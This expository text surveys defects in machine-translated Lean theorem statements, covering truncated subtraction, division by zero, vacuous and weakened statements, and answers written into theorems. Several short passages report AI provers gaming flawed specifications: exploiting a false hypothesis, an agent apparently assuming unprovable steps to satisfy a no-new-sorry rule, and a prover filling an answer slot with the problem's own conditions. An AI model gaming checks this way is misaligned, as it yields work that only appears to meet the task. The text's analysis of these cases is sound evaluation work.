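Thomas Zhu reported the error on 1 May 2025 in the ProverBench discussion that Rute had started. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved the item by switching to `exfalso` and deriving False from the hypothesis, while Kimina-Prover had not solved it. The benchmark therefore credited DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for a proof that doesn't involve fourth roots and marked Kimina-Prover down on a problem that could be solved only by exploiting the error. One item isn't enough to show whether provers learn to look for such errors, which is discussed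 in a later section.

Both teams had missed the mistake. Mert Ünsal, of the Kimina team, thought their copy of miniF2F contained all the corrections by Harmonic, a company that builds theorem provers, plus some more. Harmonic had corrected this item, but the Kimina copy still had the old version. Zhu submitted a repair, and Ünsal accepted it the same day. Making the exponent real, as in `(1 / 4 : ℝ)`, is enough to fix the statement.

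### Trivial, false and unexpectedly hard statements

Truncated subtraction can make a conclusion trivial. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that a natural number A is at least as large as another, B. If the translator writes the conclusion as A − B ≥ 0, the lemma `Nat.zero_le` proves it for any A and B, because every natural number is at least 0. Writing B ≤ A preserves the problem, and A and B can remain natural numbers.

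Division by 0 can have the same effect. In the 2023 discussion, Voss mentions a theorem that looks alarming:

```lean
theorem odd_looking : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ k : ℕ, n / k = k :=
  fun n => ⟨0, Nat.div_zero n⟩
```

With exact division, n/k = k means n = k², so the statement appears to claim that every positive whole number is a perfect square. The proof picks k = 0, and both sides are 0 because division by zero returns 0.

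More often, truncation makes a true claim false. In problem 5164 of FormalMATH, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains all of M and also the number 1, from b = 2, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version states this with a and b as natural numbers. Lean subtracts before it adds 5, and b² is at most 4b for b from 1 to 4, so in all four cases the difference is 0 and the expression equals 5. N therefore lacks 2, which is in M.

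| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 on paper | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In Lean, N has lost both 1 and 2, while M still contains 2 = 1² + 1. The statement is therefore false, and its reverse is true, since N is a proper subset of M. The error comes from the order of the terms. Writing b² + 5 − 4b would have given the right values in the natural numbers, because the subtraction would never have gone below 0.

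Ammanamanchi and colleagues use another example to teach language models about truncation. The problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for days t from 1 to 6 and asks on which day P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The translation declares t as a natural number and claims that P = 160 if and only if t = 2. On every permitted day t² is smaller than 12t, so t² − 12t is 0 in Lean and P is always 180. The claim therefore fails at t = 2, because P is not 160 there.

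The type of defect depends on how the problem is translated. If the translator had instead made P = 160 a hypothesis and t = 2 the conclusion, the same truncation would have made the statement vacuous, because no permitted t would have satisfied the hypotheses. Expert iteration would keep such a statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also quote a translation in which truncated subtraction removes the only solution. The problem is to find all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n², and the answer is k = 2, n = 4. For these values, 7² − 3⁴ = −32, which divides 2⁴ + 4² = 32. In the natural numbers the difference becomes 0, which does not divide 32. Rounding down also changes the answer when the problem is to find the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The correct answer is 5, but with natural-number division 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n = 9, so the answer becomes 9.

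Default values can also leave a statement true and complicate its proof. The miniF2F problem amc12b_2021_p3 gives the equation

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

and asks for a proof that x = 3/4. On paper, writing the equation already implies that no denominator is 0. In Lean the left side has a value for every real x, so a proof that clears the denominators first has to exclude three more cases:

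- For x = −3, the innermost denominator is 0, and the left side is 8/3.
- For x = −4, the middle denominator is 0, and the left side is 3.
- For x = −11/3, the outer denominator is 0, and the left side is 2.

None of these equals 144/53, so the theorem is still true. Deming Xu, who raised the problem in the ProverBench discussion, could not get a DeepSeek model to prove it. The usual tactic for clearing denominators, `field_simp`, needs a proof that they are non-zero. Xu eventually proved the theorem by splitting into cases.

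Much of this difficulty depends on the proof method. Lean's default value 1/0 = 0, which creates the extra cases, also makes 1/(1/A) = A true for every A. A proof can therefore start from the outside, where subtracting 2 gives 1/A = 38/53 for the outer denominator A. Inverting gives A = 53/38, and two more inversions lead to x = 3/4 without any special cases. Xu's experience shows that a standard approach can fail on such items, but not how much harder they are for provers in general.

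These operations are common in machine-made statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built checkers that look for missing guards. On the 5,560 statements in FormalMATH, the checkers raised 1,127 warnings about division by zero, 582 about natural-number subtraction, 423 about integer division and 351 about functions such as the square root. A warning means only that the checker could not confirm that the operation was safe, so there are fewer actual defects than warnings.

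### Choosing types and adding guards

The simplest repair is to compute in a larger number system. With integers instead of natural numbers, Problem 5164 and the problem about day t become true as intended. With real numbers, 1/4 is a quarter. The conversion has to come before the operation, because `(a : ℤ) - b` subtracts integers, whereas `((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)` truncates before converting.

This repair can create other problems. A variable changed from a natural number to an integer may need a new hypothesis that it isn't negative. Integer division still rounds. Division of real numbers doesn't round, but Lean can no longer decide equations by plain computation, and divisibility becomes trivial because every non-zero real number divides every other. In the problem about 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ, the powers therefore have to be integers, but the exponents k and n should stay natural numbers because 7 to a negative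 power is not an integer.

Zhu suggested disabling division for natural numbers and integers during automatic translation. The fourth root in mathd_algebra_275 would then probably have caused a compilation error instead of going unnoticed. Problems that are about whole-number quotients would need another notation, and natural-number subtraction would still truncate.

The other main repair is to add a guard. For a − b the guard is b ≤ a, and for a/b it is b ≠ 0. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the function ζ, includes the guard s ≠ 1 because ζ is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics. In Lean, as James Hanson explains in Boldt's discussion, the convention 1/0 = 0 and the definition of ζ give it the value ½(γ − log 4π) ≈ −0.98 there, where γ is Euler's constant. If this value were 0, some seemingly harmless versions of the hypothesis would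 be trivially false. Mathlib contains a proof that it isn't 0, so the guard is not strictly necessary, but it means readers don't have to know any of this.

A guard can also do harm if the type is wrong. The obvious guard for the natural-number version of t² − 12t + 180 is 12t ≤ t², but no t from 1 to 6 satisfies it, so adding it as a hypothesis would turn a false statement into a vacuous one. The difference t² − 12t is supposed to be negative here, so only changing the type or reordering the terms would fix the statement.

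Where a guard belongs depends on where the operation appears. In the ProverBench discussion, Joseph Myers described the convention used in IMOLean, a collection of formalized IMO problems. If a function with a restricted domain appears in a hypothesis, the formal statement gets an extra hypothesis that the function's arguments lie in that domain. If the function appears in the conclusion, this requirement becomes part of the conclusion, so the prover has to establish it. The reasoning is that a problem requiring a proof about a quotient also implicitly requires a proof that the quotient exists.

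Suppose the task is to show that a/b ≤ 1 for real numbers with 0 ≤ a ≤ b and a + b > 0. Under Myers's convention, the conclusion becomes b ≠ 0 and a/b ≤ 1. Without b ≠ 0 in the conclusion, Lean accepts a proof that never uses a + b > 0, because Lean defines a/b as 0 when b = 0. If the translator made b ≠ 0 a hypothesis instead, the prover could assume something it was supposed to show.

The convention makes statements longer and some proofs harder. It also lets the writer omit a guard that is "sufficiently obvious", which suits an experienced formalizer but gives an automatic translator no definite rule. It would not have prevented the error in mathd_algebra_275, because dividing the natural number 1 by 4 is within the operation's domain. A translator has to choose the right types before deciding which guards to add.

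Chen and colleagues tell their judge to reject a lemma that holds in ordinary mathematics but fails in Lean because of a default value. An example is a lemma that bounds a positive quantity by an infinite sum without assuming that the sum converges, since Lean defines a divergent sum as 0. The rule suits their system, which needs lemmas that Lean can prove. A dataset also needs to avoid the opposite error, a statement that Lean can prove only because of a default value.

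## Statements that a single automated step proves

The conclusion A − B ≥ 0 from the previous section is trivial because it lacks content. It holds for all natural numbers A and B, whatever the problem was about. People also call a statement trivial if a standard tactic proves it or if a mathematician sees the proof at once. These properties often occur together, but a statement can have one without the others, and only lack of content is always a defect.

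### Statements with no content

A statement has no content if it stays true when arbitrary functions, numbers and properties replace the ones in the problem. The even-function theorem has content by this test, because it fails when the formula is replaced with f(x) = x² + 1, which is even whatever the value of a. The test doesn't suit exercises in pure logic, which are supposed to hold for arbitrary properties, but few competition or textbook problems are like that.

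*Lean-GAP* lists eleven suspicious patterns and counts them in five models' translations of 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. Three of the patterns concern missing content:

- The conclusion is the constant `True`.
- The file defines a concept from the exercise as `True`.
- The statement claims only that something exists and puts no condition on it, as in `∃ x, True` or `∃ x, x = x`.

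| Model | Conclusion `True` | Concept defined as `True` | Unconstrained existential | Declarations | Share with any of the eleven patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 14 | 54 | 4,679 | 1.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3,858 | 0.6% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 0 | 0 | 66 | 2,334 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5 | 0 | 27 | 3,340 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85 | 0 | 2 | 2,009 | 4.6% |

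*Lean-GAP* detects the patterns with text searches and a few simple queries, so some of the 54 and 66 existentials may be sound. For example, `∃ e : G ≃* H, True` states that the groups G and H are isomorphic, which may be exactly what the exercise asks for.

If a theorem's conclusion is a concept defined as `True`, nothing remains to prove. But when the concept is a hypothesis, this definition means the hypothesis no longer restricts anything, and the theorem may well become false. *Lean-GAP* incorrectly describes every theorem that mentions such a concept as automatically satisfied.

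A statement with a free parameter in place of the answer, such as `(answer : Prop) : M ∈ B ↔ answer`, has no proof, because a theorem has to hold for every value of its variables and this one fails when `answer` is the negation of `M ∈ B`. *Lean-GAP* makes a similar mistake here, calling the pattern vacuously true because `answer` could be `M ∈ B` itself. The statement would be trivial only if it claimed that *some* such answer exists.

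### An "if" in place of an "and"

A text search would miss the logical slip in an example from Xin and colleagues' appendix. The problem defines F(k) as the binomial coefficient "k + 2 choose 2" and f(k) as "k + 1 choose 1", which is just k + 1. It asserts, roughly, that for every n ≥ 2 some k satisfies f(k) = n(n − 1)/2, some m satisfies F(m) = n(n − 1)/2, and m = k. With both functions written out, the translation amounts to:

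```lean
theorem binomial_example (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ k : ℕ, (k + 1).choose 1 = n * (n - 1) / 2 →
      ∃ m : ℕ, (m + 2).choose 2 = n * (n - 1) / 2 → m = k
```

This statement has the form "there is a k such that, if A(k), then B(k)". An implication with a false premise is true, so any k for which A(k) is false proves the statement. Here A(k) is the equation k + 1 = n(n − 1)/2, which is false when k = n(n − 1)/2.

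The inner claim about m has the same form, and choosing m = k makes its conclusion true. So in fact every k works, and a short proof can pick 0 both times:

```lean
  exact ⟨0, fun _ => ⟨0, fun _ => rfl⟩⟩
```

The proof uses no properties of F, f or n, so it would work for any other functions. Xin and colleagues nevertheless describe the translation as "semantically faithful and effective" and approve of its quantifiers and implications.

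A translator needs "and" instead of "if … then" to say that some k has both property A and property B. But making that change in both places gives a false statement. For n = 3, the equations become k + 1 = 3 and (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 = 3, so k = 2 and m = 1. The two numbers agree only for n = 2. The informal problem therefore seems to be wrong too, and proving the trivial version did not reveal this.

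### What the automatic tactics do

How easy a statement is to prove automatically depends on the tool. The Lean community's manual page *Automation* describes most of the common tactics, and *The grind tactic* in The Lean Language Reference covers the newest.

| Tactic | Method | A goal it proves |
|---|---|---|
| `simp` | rewrites the goal with lemmas that library authors have tagged for simplification | x + 0 = x |
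| `norm_num` | evaluates numerical expressions, using the machinery of `simp` | 2⁶ + 6² = 100 |
| `omega` | solves linear equations and inequalities in whole numbers | 2x ≠ 7 for every integer x |
| `decide` | computes whether the statement is true and turns a positive result into a proof | 2 + 2 ≠ 5 |
| `aesop` | searches for a proof with registered rules and simplifies along the way | everything in both A and B is in A |
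| `grind` | assumes the goal is false and combines several solvers to derive a contradiction | if a = b and b = c, then a = c |

In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Kyle Miller explains that `decide` works only if Lean can find a procedure that evaluates the statement to true or false. Ruben Van de Velde adds that even then, speed can be a problem.

A definition of triviality based on automated tools has to specify those tools. A statement is trivial relative to a list of tactics, a time limit for each tactic, and a version of Lean and Mathlib if at least one tactic on the list proves it within its time limit.

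Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, uses a test of this kind in a system that checks whether theorems are new. It tries `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega`, `tauto` (for propositional logic) and `aesop`, in that order, and stops at the first success. The limit is 30 seconds for `aesop` and 10 for each of the others. Porto stresses that the result depends on the formal statement as well as the tactic and the time allowed. `aesop` can prove one translation of an informal theorem in seconds but need more than ten times the limit for another, depending on the definitions the translator chose.

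Lean has a tactic called `trivial`, which tries a few simple steps, and users can extend it with one line of code to also try `simp`. In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,000 gaps that Lean users had left in real projects, and it closed 2.1% of them. A longer list of tactics closed 8.4%. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 closed 6.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 closed 7.8%, so a gap that a tactic can close isn't always easy for a language model.

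The share also depends on where the statements come from. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) extracted 518,000 intermediate steps from proof sketches and proved 41% of them with a list of tactics that included `norm_num`, `simp` and `aesop`.

A one-step proof does not show whether a statement is vacuous or just easy, because `grind` can prove both kinds by finding a contradiction among the hypotheses and the negated goal. Xin and colleagues' appendix presents a vacuous statement as a simple success. It defines f(x) = x³ − ax − 1 and claims that if every x with f(x) ≤ 0 is below −1 or above 1, then a = 3. But f(0) = −1 for every a, and 0 is neither below −1 nor above 1, so the premise is always false. The premise comes after the colon, as part of the conclusion, so a search for a contradiction among the theorem's listed hypotheses would not find one.

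### Easy statements with content

The miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_15 defines an operation on positive integers by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Older versions represent the operation by a function s. In Lean 4 notation:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_15 (s : ℕ → ℕ → ℕ)
    (h₀ : ∀ a b, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b → s a b = a ^ b + b ^ a) :
    s 2 6 = 100
```

Harmonic's version leaves out the operation:

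```lean
theorem formal_2895 : 2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100
```

Only 64 + 36 = 100 remains to be proved, which `norm_num` does by computation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class this as an incorrect translation because the translator has already done the substitution. `norm_num` alone fails on the older version because it doesn't use h₀ unless h₀ is supplied explicitly. `aesop` simplifies with hypotheses and may well prove both versions, in which case a list of tactics that includes `aesop` would not distinguish them.

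Harmonic's version has content, since replacing 100 by 99 would make it false. The original exercise was already easy, and its proof needs only one more step than Harmonic's. But that step is to apply an unfamiliar definition, which is the point of the exercise, so Harmonic's version is a poor test of it.

A faithful translation can also have a one-step proof. Another of Xin and colleagues' examples gives three vectors with a·b = −3, a·c = 4 and b·c = 6, and asks for a proof that b·(7c − 2a) = 48. The translation writes out the coordinates, and `linarith` finishes the proof by combining the hypotheses, as a student would by calculating 7 · 6 − 2 · (−3) = 48. The statement is not defective, though it is trivial relative to any list that contains `linarith`.

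### Deep theorems, large computations and new tactics

A single step can prove any theorem that the library already contains, however deep. Even Fermat's Last Theorem would take one step in a project that imported a complete Lean proof of it. The tactic `exact?` searches the library for a result that closes the goal. One exercise in *Lean-GAP* is to prove Fermat's little theorem, aᵖ ≡ a modulo a prime p, from Lagrange's theorem about the sizes of subgroups. Mathlib contains the result in a closely related form, so a prover can cite it and skip the group theory. *Lean-GAP* also has a version with Lagrange's theorem as a hypothesis, but a proof need not use it.

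For this reason, Porto treats a success of `exact?` as a sign that the theorem is already known, not that it is trivial. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because `simp`, `aesop` and `grind` also use library lemmas. In the version of Mathlib that Porto used, `norm_num` proves in one step that √2 is irrational, so Porto's system skips `norm_num` for every statement that contains the word "Irrational". This gives the verdict a mathematician would want, but someone had to notice the problem and add an exception for that word.

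Finite computations are another difficulty, because `decide` could in principle settle any question with finitely many cases, including whether White can force a win at chess. The definition is therefore useless without a time limit. The Lean Language Reference uses `grind` to prove a much smaller example, that if x²y = 1 and xy² = y modulo 11, then yx = 1. A student would note that y isn't 0 and cancel it from the second equation, but an exhaustive check of just 121 pairs also proves the statement, without using cancellation.

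If the original problem is about every prime but the formal translation covers only 11, a computation can replace the argument. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean's `decide` can make a task trivial when the goal is too concrete. They also warn about `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and so requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

The number of cases a statement covers is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove. The tactic `bv_decide` calls an external solver to prove that (a AND b) + (a XOR b) = a OR b for all 64-bit numbers a and b, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. A person can see that this is true because a AND b and a XOR b never both have a 1 in the same position, so the addition never carries.

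Some limits on what a single automated step can prove come from the tool's implementation rather than the mathematics. According to Mathlib's documentation, the proofs that `norm_num` builds for primes above 25 bits, or about 33 million, seem to overflow the kernel's memory stack. The statement that a number is prime is therefore trivial for a small prime but not for a larger one.

New tactics also change the result. Lean 4.22, released in August 2025, introduced `grind`, which can prove the following in one call:

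if a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7, then a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 9.

This is a respectable competition exercise, and none of the other five tactics in the table is designed for such equations. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Quick Start*, Mathlib's maintainers will gradually label its lemmas for `grind`, so the tactic will prove more as the library changes. A claim that a statement is non-trivial should therefore specify a version and a list of tactics. Porto's list, for instance, omits `grind` although the system runs on Lean 4.29.

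### How LeanConjecturer filters its conjectures

Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, generated formal statements with no informal source. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 Mathlib files, one at a time, and asked for as many similar theorems as possible, in up to 15 rounds per file. Three filters followed:

| Stage | Conjectures left | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| o3 generates a conjecture | 12,289 | 100% |
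| Lean accepts its syntax | 10,950 | 89% |
| `exact?` fails to prove it | 4,130 | 34% |
| `aesop` fails to prove it | 3,776 | 31% |

`exact?` eliminated 6,820 conjectures, most of the total removed. It searched Mathlib and the conjectures from earlier rounds, so the 6,820 include repetitions of the model's own output. `aesop` removed only 354, or 9% of those that remained. Onda and colleagues call the remaining conjectures non-trivial, but they used a release candidate of Lean 4.18, which predates `grind`.

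`aesop` can also fail because a conjecture is false, as Onda and colleagues acknowledge. Since it can't prove false statements, removing everything it proves increases the share of false ones among those left. In a separate experiment, they ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 192 conjectures about the interior and closure of sets, and it proved 47 with 128 attempts at each. Nobody knows how many of the other 145 are false and how many are true but too hard for the prover.

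Some of the conjectures that Onda and colleagues verified are easy for a mathematician. A set A is pre-open if it lies in the interior of its closure, and semi-open if it lies in the closure of its interior. One result they highlight is that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. Taking the closure of both sides of A ⊆ interior(closure(A)) gives closure(A) ⊆ closure(interior(closure(A))), which is the claim. They concede that the proof is straightforward. Their list also includes the fact that the empty set is pre-open. By default, `aesop` doesn't replace a new term like "pre-open" with its definition, so it can fail to prove an easy statement just because the statement uses a new term.

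### Reasons to keep some easy statements

Onda and colleagues kept the conjectures that `aesop` could prove and made them available for reinforcement learning. Their training method samples many proofs of the same statement and reinforces those that do better than average, so the prover learns nothing from a statement if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. A weak prover therefore needs statements easy enough to solve at least occasionally, although a strong prover would learn nothing from the same statements. Some research groups select statements by the prover's own pass rate, which a later section discusses.

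The experiment included no comparison model trained without the easy statements, so the results do not show how much those statements helped. Over 34 passes through the training data, successful attempts on the 192 conjectures rose from 2,285 to 5,307 out of 24,576, but the number of conjectures solved at least once rose only from 47 to 50. The prover mostly became more reliable on statements it could already prove. It solved 9 of 14 conjectures about a related kind of set both before and after training.

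To remove overly simple statements, Xin and colleagues had their model rate each one on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "poor", and they discarded those with the two lowest grades. They then trained one model on proofs of high-rated statements and another on an equal amount of proofs of low-rated ones. With 128 attempts per problem, the first solved 42.6% of miniF2F's test problems and the second 38.1%, compared with 27.5% for the model before training. Training on the statements they would have discarded thus produced about 70% as much improvement as training on the high-rated ones.

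That is only indirect evidence for keeping easy statements, because the rating also measures things other than difficulty. The criteria in the prompt are relevance to current research, depth, links to other disciplines, the community's needs and innovation. A faithful but old-fashioned exercise could score badly on most of these without being easy.

Whether easy statements are useful also depends on the dataset's purpose. *ProofOptimizer* trains models to shorten proofs, and a one-tactic proof leaves almost nothing to shorten, so discarding 41% of the statements makes sense there. Neither consideration justifies keeping statements with no content. A weak prover can learn to use `linarith` just as well from the dot-product exercise, whose proof also contains the intended calculation.

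## Statements weaker than the problem they were meant to express

A translation can leave out part of the problem even when its hypotheses are consistent, its arithmetic is safe and its proof is nontrivial. Such a statement is weakened, meaning that the intended claim implies it but not conversely.

Removing a requirement from a theorem's conclusion weakens the theorem, and so does adding a hypothesis, because the theorem then covers fewer cases. Removing a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, often strong enough to be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with dropped subgoals and describe both as leaving a statement weaker and easier to prove, which is right only for the subgoals.

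Their own example shows the difference. In a ProofNet exercise, T is a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V, and the task is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The translation omits "finite-dimensional", which they call essential. It is still true without that hypothesis, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space works as U. The translation is therefore a stronger theorem than the exercise.

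### Parts and conditions that go missing

Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO concerns the sides a, b and c of a triangle. It asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

and for the cases in which equality holds. The miniF2F translation stops at the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count a missing equality case like this as an incomplete translation.

How much the omission matters depends on the proof. For any triangle there are positive numbers x, y and z with a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y, and the left side then equals

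2xyz · ((y − z)²/z + (z − x)²/x + (x − y)²/y).

This is never negative, and it is 0 only if x = y = z, so equality holds exactly for equilateral triangles. This proof therefore also solves the second half of the problem. A proof by `nlinarith`, a solver for polynomial inequalities, may not show when equality holds.

Losing a condition on an object that is supposed to exist can do more damage. In a finite group, a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of p. A standard exercise is to show that a group with 56 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 56. The proof is a count. If the Sylow 7-subgroup is not normal, there are eight of them, with 48 elements of order 7 between them. The remaining 8 elements leave room for only one Sylow 2-subgroup, which is therefore normal. Suppose a translator writes:

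```lean
theorem sylow_56 {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G]
    (hG : Nat.card G = 56) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), (P : Subgroup G).Normal
```

A formal statement that every group with 56 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some p must require p to be prime and to divide 56. Mathlib's `Sylow p G` accepts any natural number p, and for p = 1 the only such subgroup contains just the identity, so it is normal in every group. Requiring p to be prime is not enough, because 3 doesn't divide 56 and p = 3 gives the same subgroup. Without both conditions, the statement holds for every finite group.

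A translation can also require only one example where the original problem requires infinitely many. ProverBench's number_theory__p26 is the claim that for any real α there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q with |α − p/q| < 1/q². The translation is that for every n > 0 there are a pₙ and a qₙ > 0 with this property. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss pointed out that the pairs for different n need not be distinct, so the same pair can be used for every n. For α ≥ 0, p = ⌊α⌋ and q = 1 suffice.

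Voss also noticed that the informal problem is false. For α = −2, every positive fraction is more than 2 away from α. The source was presumably Dirichlet's theorem, which lets p be any integer and gives infinitely many different fractions when α is irrational. Mathlib's version says the *set* of these fractions is infinite, so repeated fractions don't count. The definition of weakening has to use a corrected problem here, because a false claim implies every statement.

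### Names that Lean declares automatically

The next ProverBench item, number_theory__p27, asks for a proof that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ for positive integers. Without its type conversions, the translation is:

```lean
theorem no_division {x y k m n : PNat}
    (h : ∃ z, x ^ m + y ^ n = z) :
    ¬ (4 * k * x * y - 1 ∣ z)
```

The variable z was meant to stand for the sum, but `∃ z` introduces it only inside h. The z in the conclusion is undeclared, so Lean's `autoImplicit` setting adds a separate variable for it, as in the false version of the even-function theorem. The hypothesis then requires only that the sum equal some number, which is always true, and the conclusion is about an unrelated z. With z = 3 and every other variable equal to 1, the divisor is 3 and the statement fails.

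This mistake usually makes a statement too strong rather than too weak, because the new variable can take any value. In one ProverBench item on the derivative of eˣ at x = e, the undeclared `e` stands for any real number, and the theorem is true, as Alex Meiburg put it, "by accident". In another, the `C` of "+ C" in an indefinite integral becomes an arbitrary number, and the theorem is false. In both items, as in the Sylow example, an object has lost its connection to the condition on it. The automatic declaration hides the loss, since Lean would otherwise have rejected the file at the undeclared name.

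In the same discussion, Thomas Zhu advised switching the setting off whenever a language model writes the statement, by putting `set_option autoImplicit false` at the top of the file. Lean then rejects undeclared names, but it still accepts a declared variable whose definition is missing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote a ProverBench problem about x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in which u abbreviates y − 2x. The translator declared u as an integer but never wrote u = y − 2x, so switching the setting off would not catch the error.

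### Added hypotheses in a formalized textbook

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. The agent stated in Lean and fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements, and stated another 12 without a complete proof. The researchers then compared each Lean statement with the book.

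Theorem 514A in the book puts no condition on the size of the matrices involved, but the Lean version adds a hypothesis, `h_norm_obligation`, that bounds a matrix norm. The Lean version of Theorem 520B adds an invertibility hypothesis. Theorem 550A covers n × n matrices of a certain kind for every n, but the Lean version consists of seven theorems, for n = 1 to 7. Definition 312A introduces three quantities, but the agent defined only one.

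The working rules may have encouraged the agent to add hypotheses. The software that ran the agent didn't let the total number of `sorry` placeholders rise, and an agent can satisfy that rule by assuming a step it can't prove. Meek and colleagues do not say this happened with Theorem 514A, but the word "obligation" in the name suggests it did.

To measure such differences, they asked a language model whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's, and whether the textbook's implied the Lean statement. They labelled a pair "faithful" if the model answered yes to both questions, "stronger" if it answered yes only to the first, and "different" if it answered no to the first. They applied the same test to two other groups' textbook projects, M2F and RepoProver.

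| Verdict | Meek and colleagues' textbook | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 54% | 73% | 82% |
| Stronger | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Different | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| Statements judged | 95 | 1,864 | 1,438 |

The 42% includes statements that are false or about something else, so it is not a rate of weakening. The second question would have separated these cases, but the published rates do not. Two of the researchers rechecked ten "different" verdicts from their own textbook and agreed with eight. If that agreement rate held for all the "different" verdicts, about a third of the statements would really diverge, but ten is a small sample. The M2F figure is even less informative, because all but 30 of its statements were compared with M2F's own description of its Lean code instead of the original book.

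The two questions are also easy to get backwards. Theorem 523A in the book assumes that three matrices are positive semi-definite. The Lean version drops this assumption because the identity holds without it, which makes the Lean version "stronger" under the rubric. The judge labeled it "different", however, and Meek and colleagues call that verdict correct.

### Answers written into the statement

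*Discover and Prove* has a name, Easy Mode, for the usual practice of writing a problem's answer into the theorem. In Hard Mode the Lean file has two placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof, and the system has to fill both. Its example is imo_1962_p2 from miniF2F:

```lean
theorem imo_1962_p2 (x : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x) (h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1)
    (h₂ : 1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)) :
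    -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8
```

The task was to determine all x that satisfy the inequality in h₂. The theorem shows that every solution lies in the given interval, but not that every number in the interval is a solution. It would remain true with a larger interval, such as −1 ≤ x < 1. The Hard Mode version requires the set of solutions to *equal* the answer, which restores the missing direction. (It also has an extra square root around the left side, so the two versions are about different inequalities.)

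Stating only one direction of an answer and revealing the answer are separate faults. A theorem stating that x solves the inequality if and only if x lies in the interval reveals the answer, which reduces the task, but the theorem is still a complete claim and is not weakened. "Determine all x" is an instruction with no truth value, so it can't imply anything, and the definition of weakening doesn't apply to it.

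Comparing systems with and without the answer can show the size of the difference. *Discover and Prove* describes a system in which a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, works out the answer in ordinary language and inserts it into the statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 then makes 32 attempts at a proof. The table compares this system's results with those of Goedel-Prover-V2 alone in Easy Mode.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved in Easy Mode | Solved in Hard Mode | Of these, with a hidden answer | Hidden answers found |
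|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 36 | 19 | 293 of 340 |
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 201 | 168 | 197 of 197 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 32 of 45 |
| FIMO (IMO shortlist problems) | 149 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 43 of 70 |

The abstract speaks of 36 PutnamBench theorems proved in Hard Mode, but 17 of them were ordinary proof problems with no answer to hide.

On miniF2F the model found every answer, so wrong answers cannot explain why the system solved 14 fewer problems than in Easy Mode. A likelier reason is that the annotators repaired about 15 errors and replaced one-directional claims with complete ones. On PutnamBench the model had the right answer for 293 problems, but the prover completed 19. In the results of *Discover and Prove*, then, the main difficulty was the formal proof, at least for these models, which may have seen the published answers in training. The paper itself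 argues that the main difficulty of many such problems is finding the answer.

Hard Mode also has a loophole, because a system can fill the answer placeholder with "the set of all x that satisfy the inequality" and prove the theorem by observing that the set equals itself. Lean can check that this answer is correct, but not whether a competition would accept it as an answer. When the prover could see both placeholders, it sometimes copied the problem's conditions in this way, and the annotators had to remove such proofs by hand.

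### Erdős Problem 124

In the cases so far, someone lost part of a problem while translating it or started from a faulty exercise. The best-known case began when the mathematician who posed the problem left something out.

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 concerns several different bases, each at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) for the bases d add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of numbers, one for each base, whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1.

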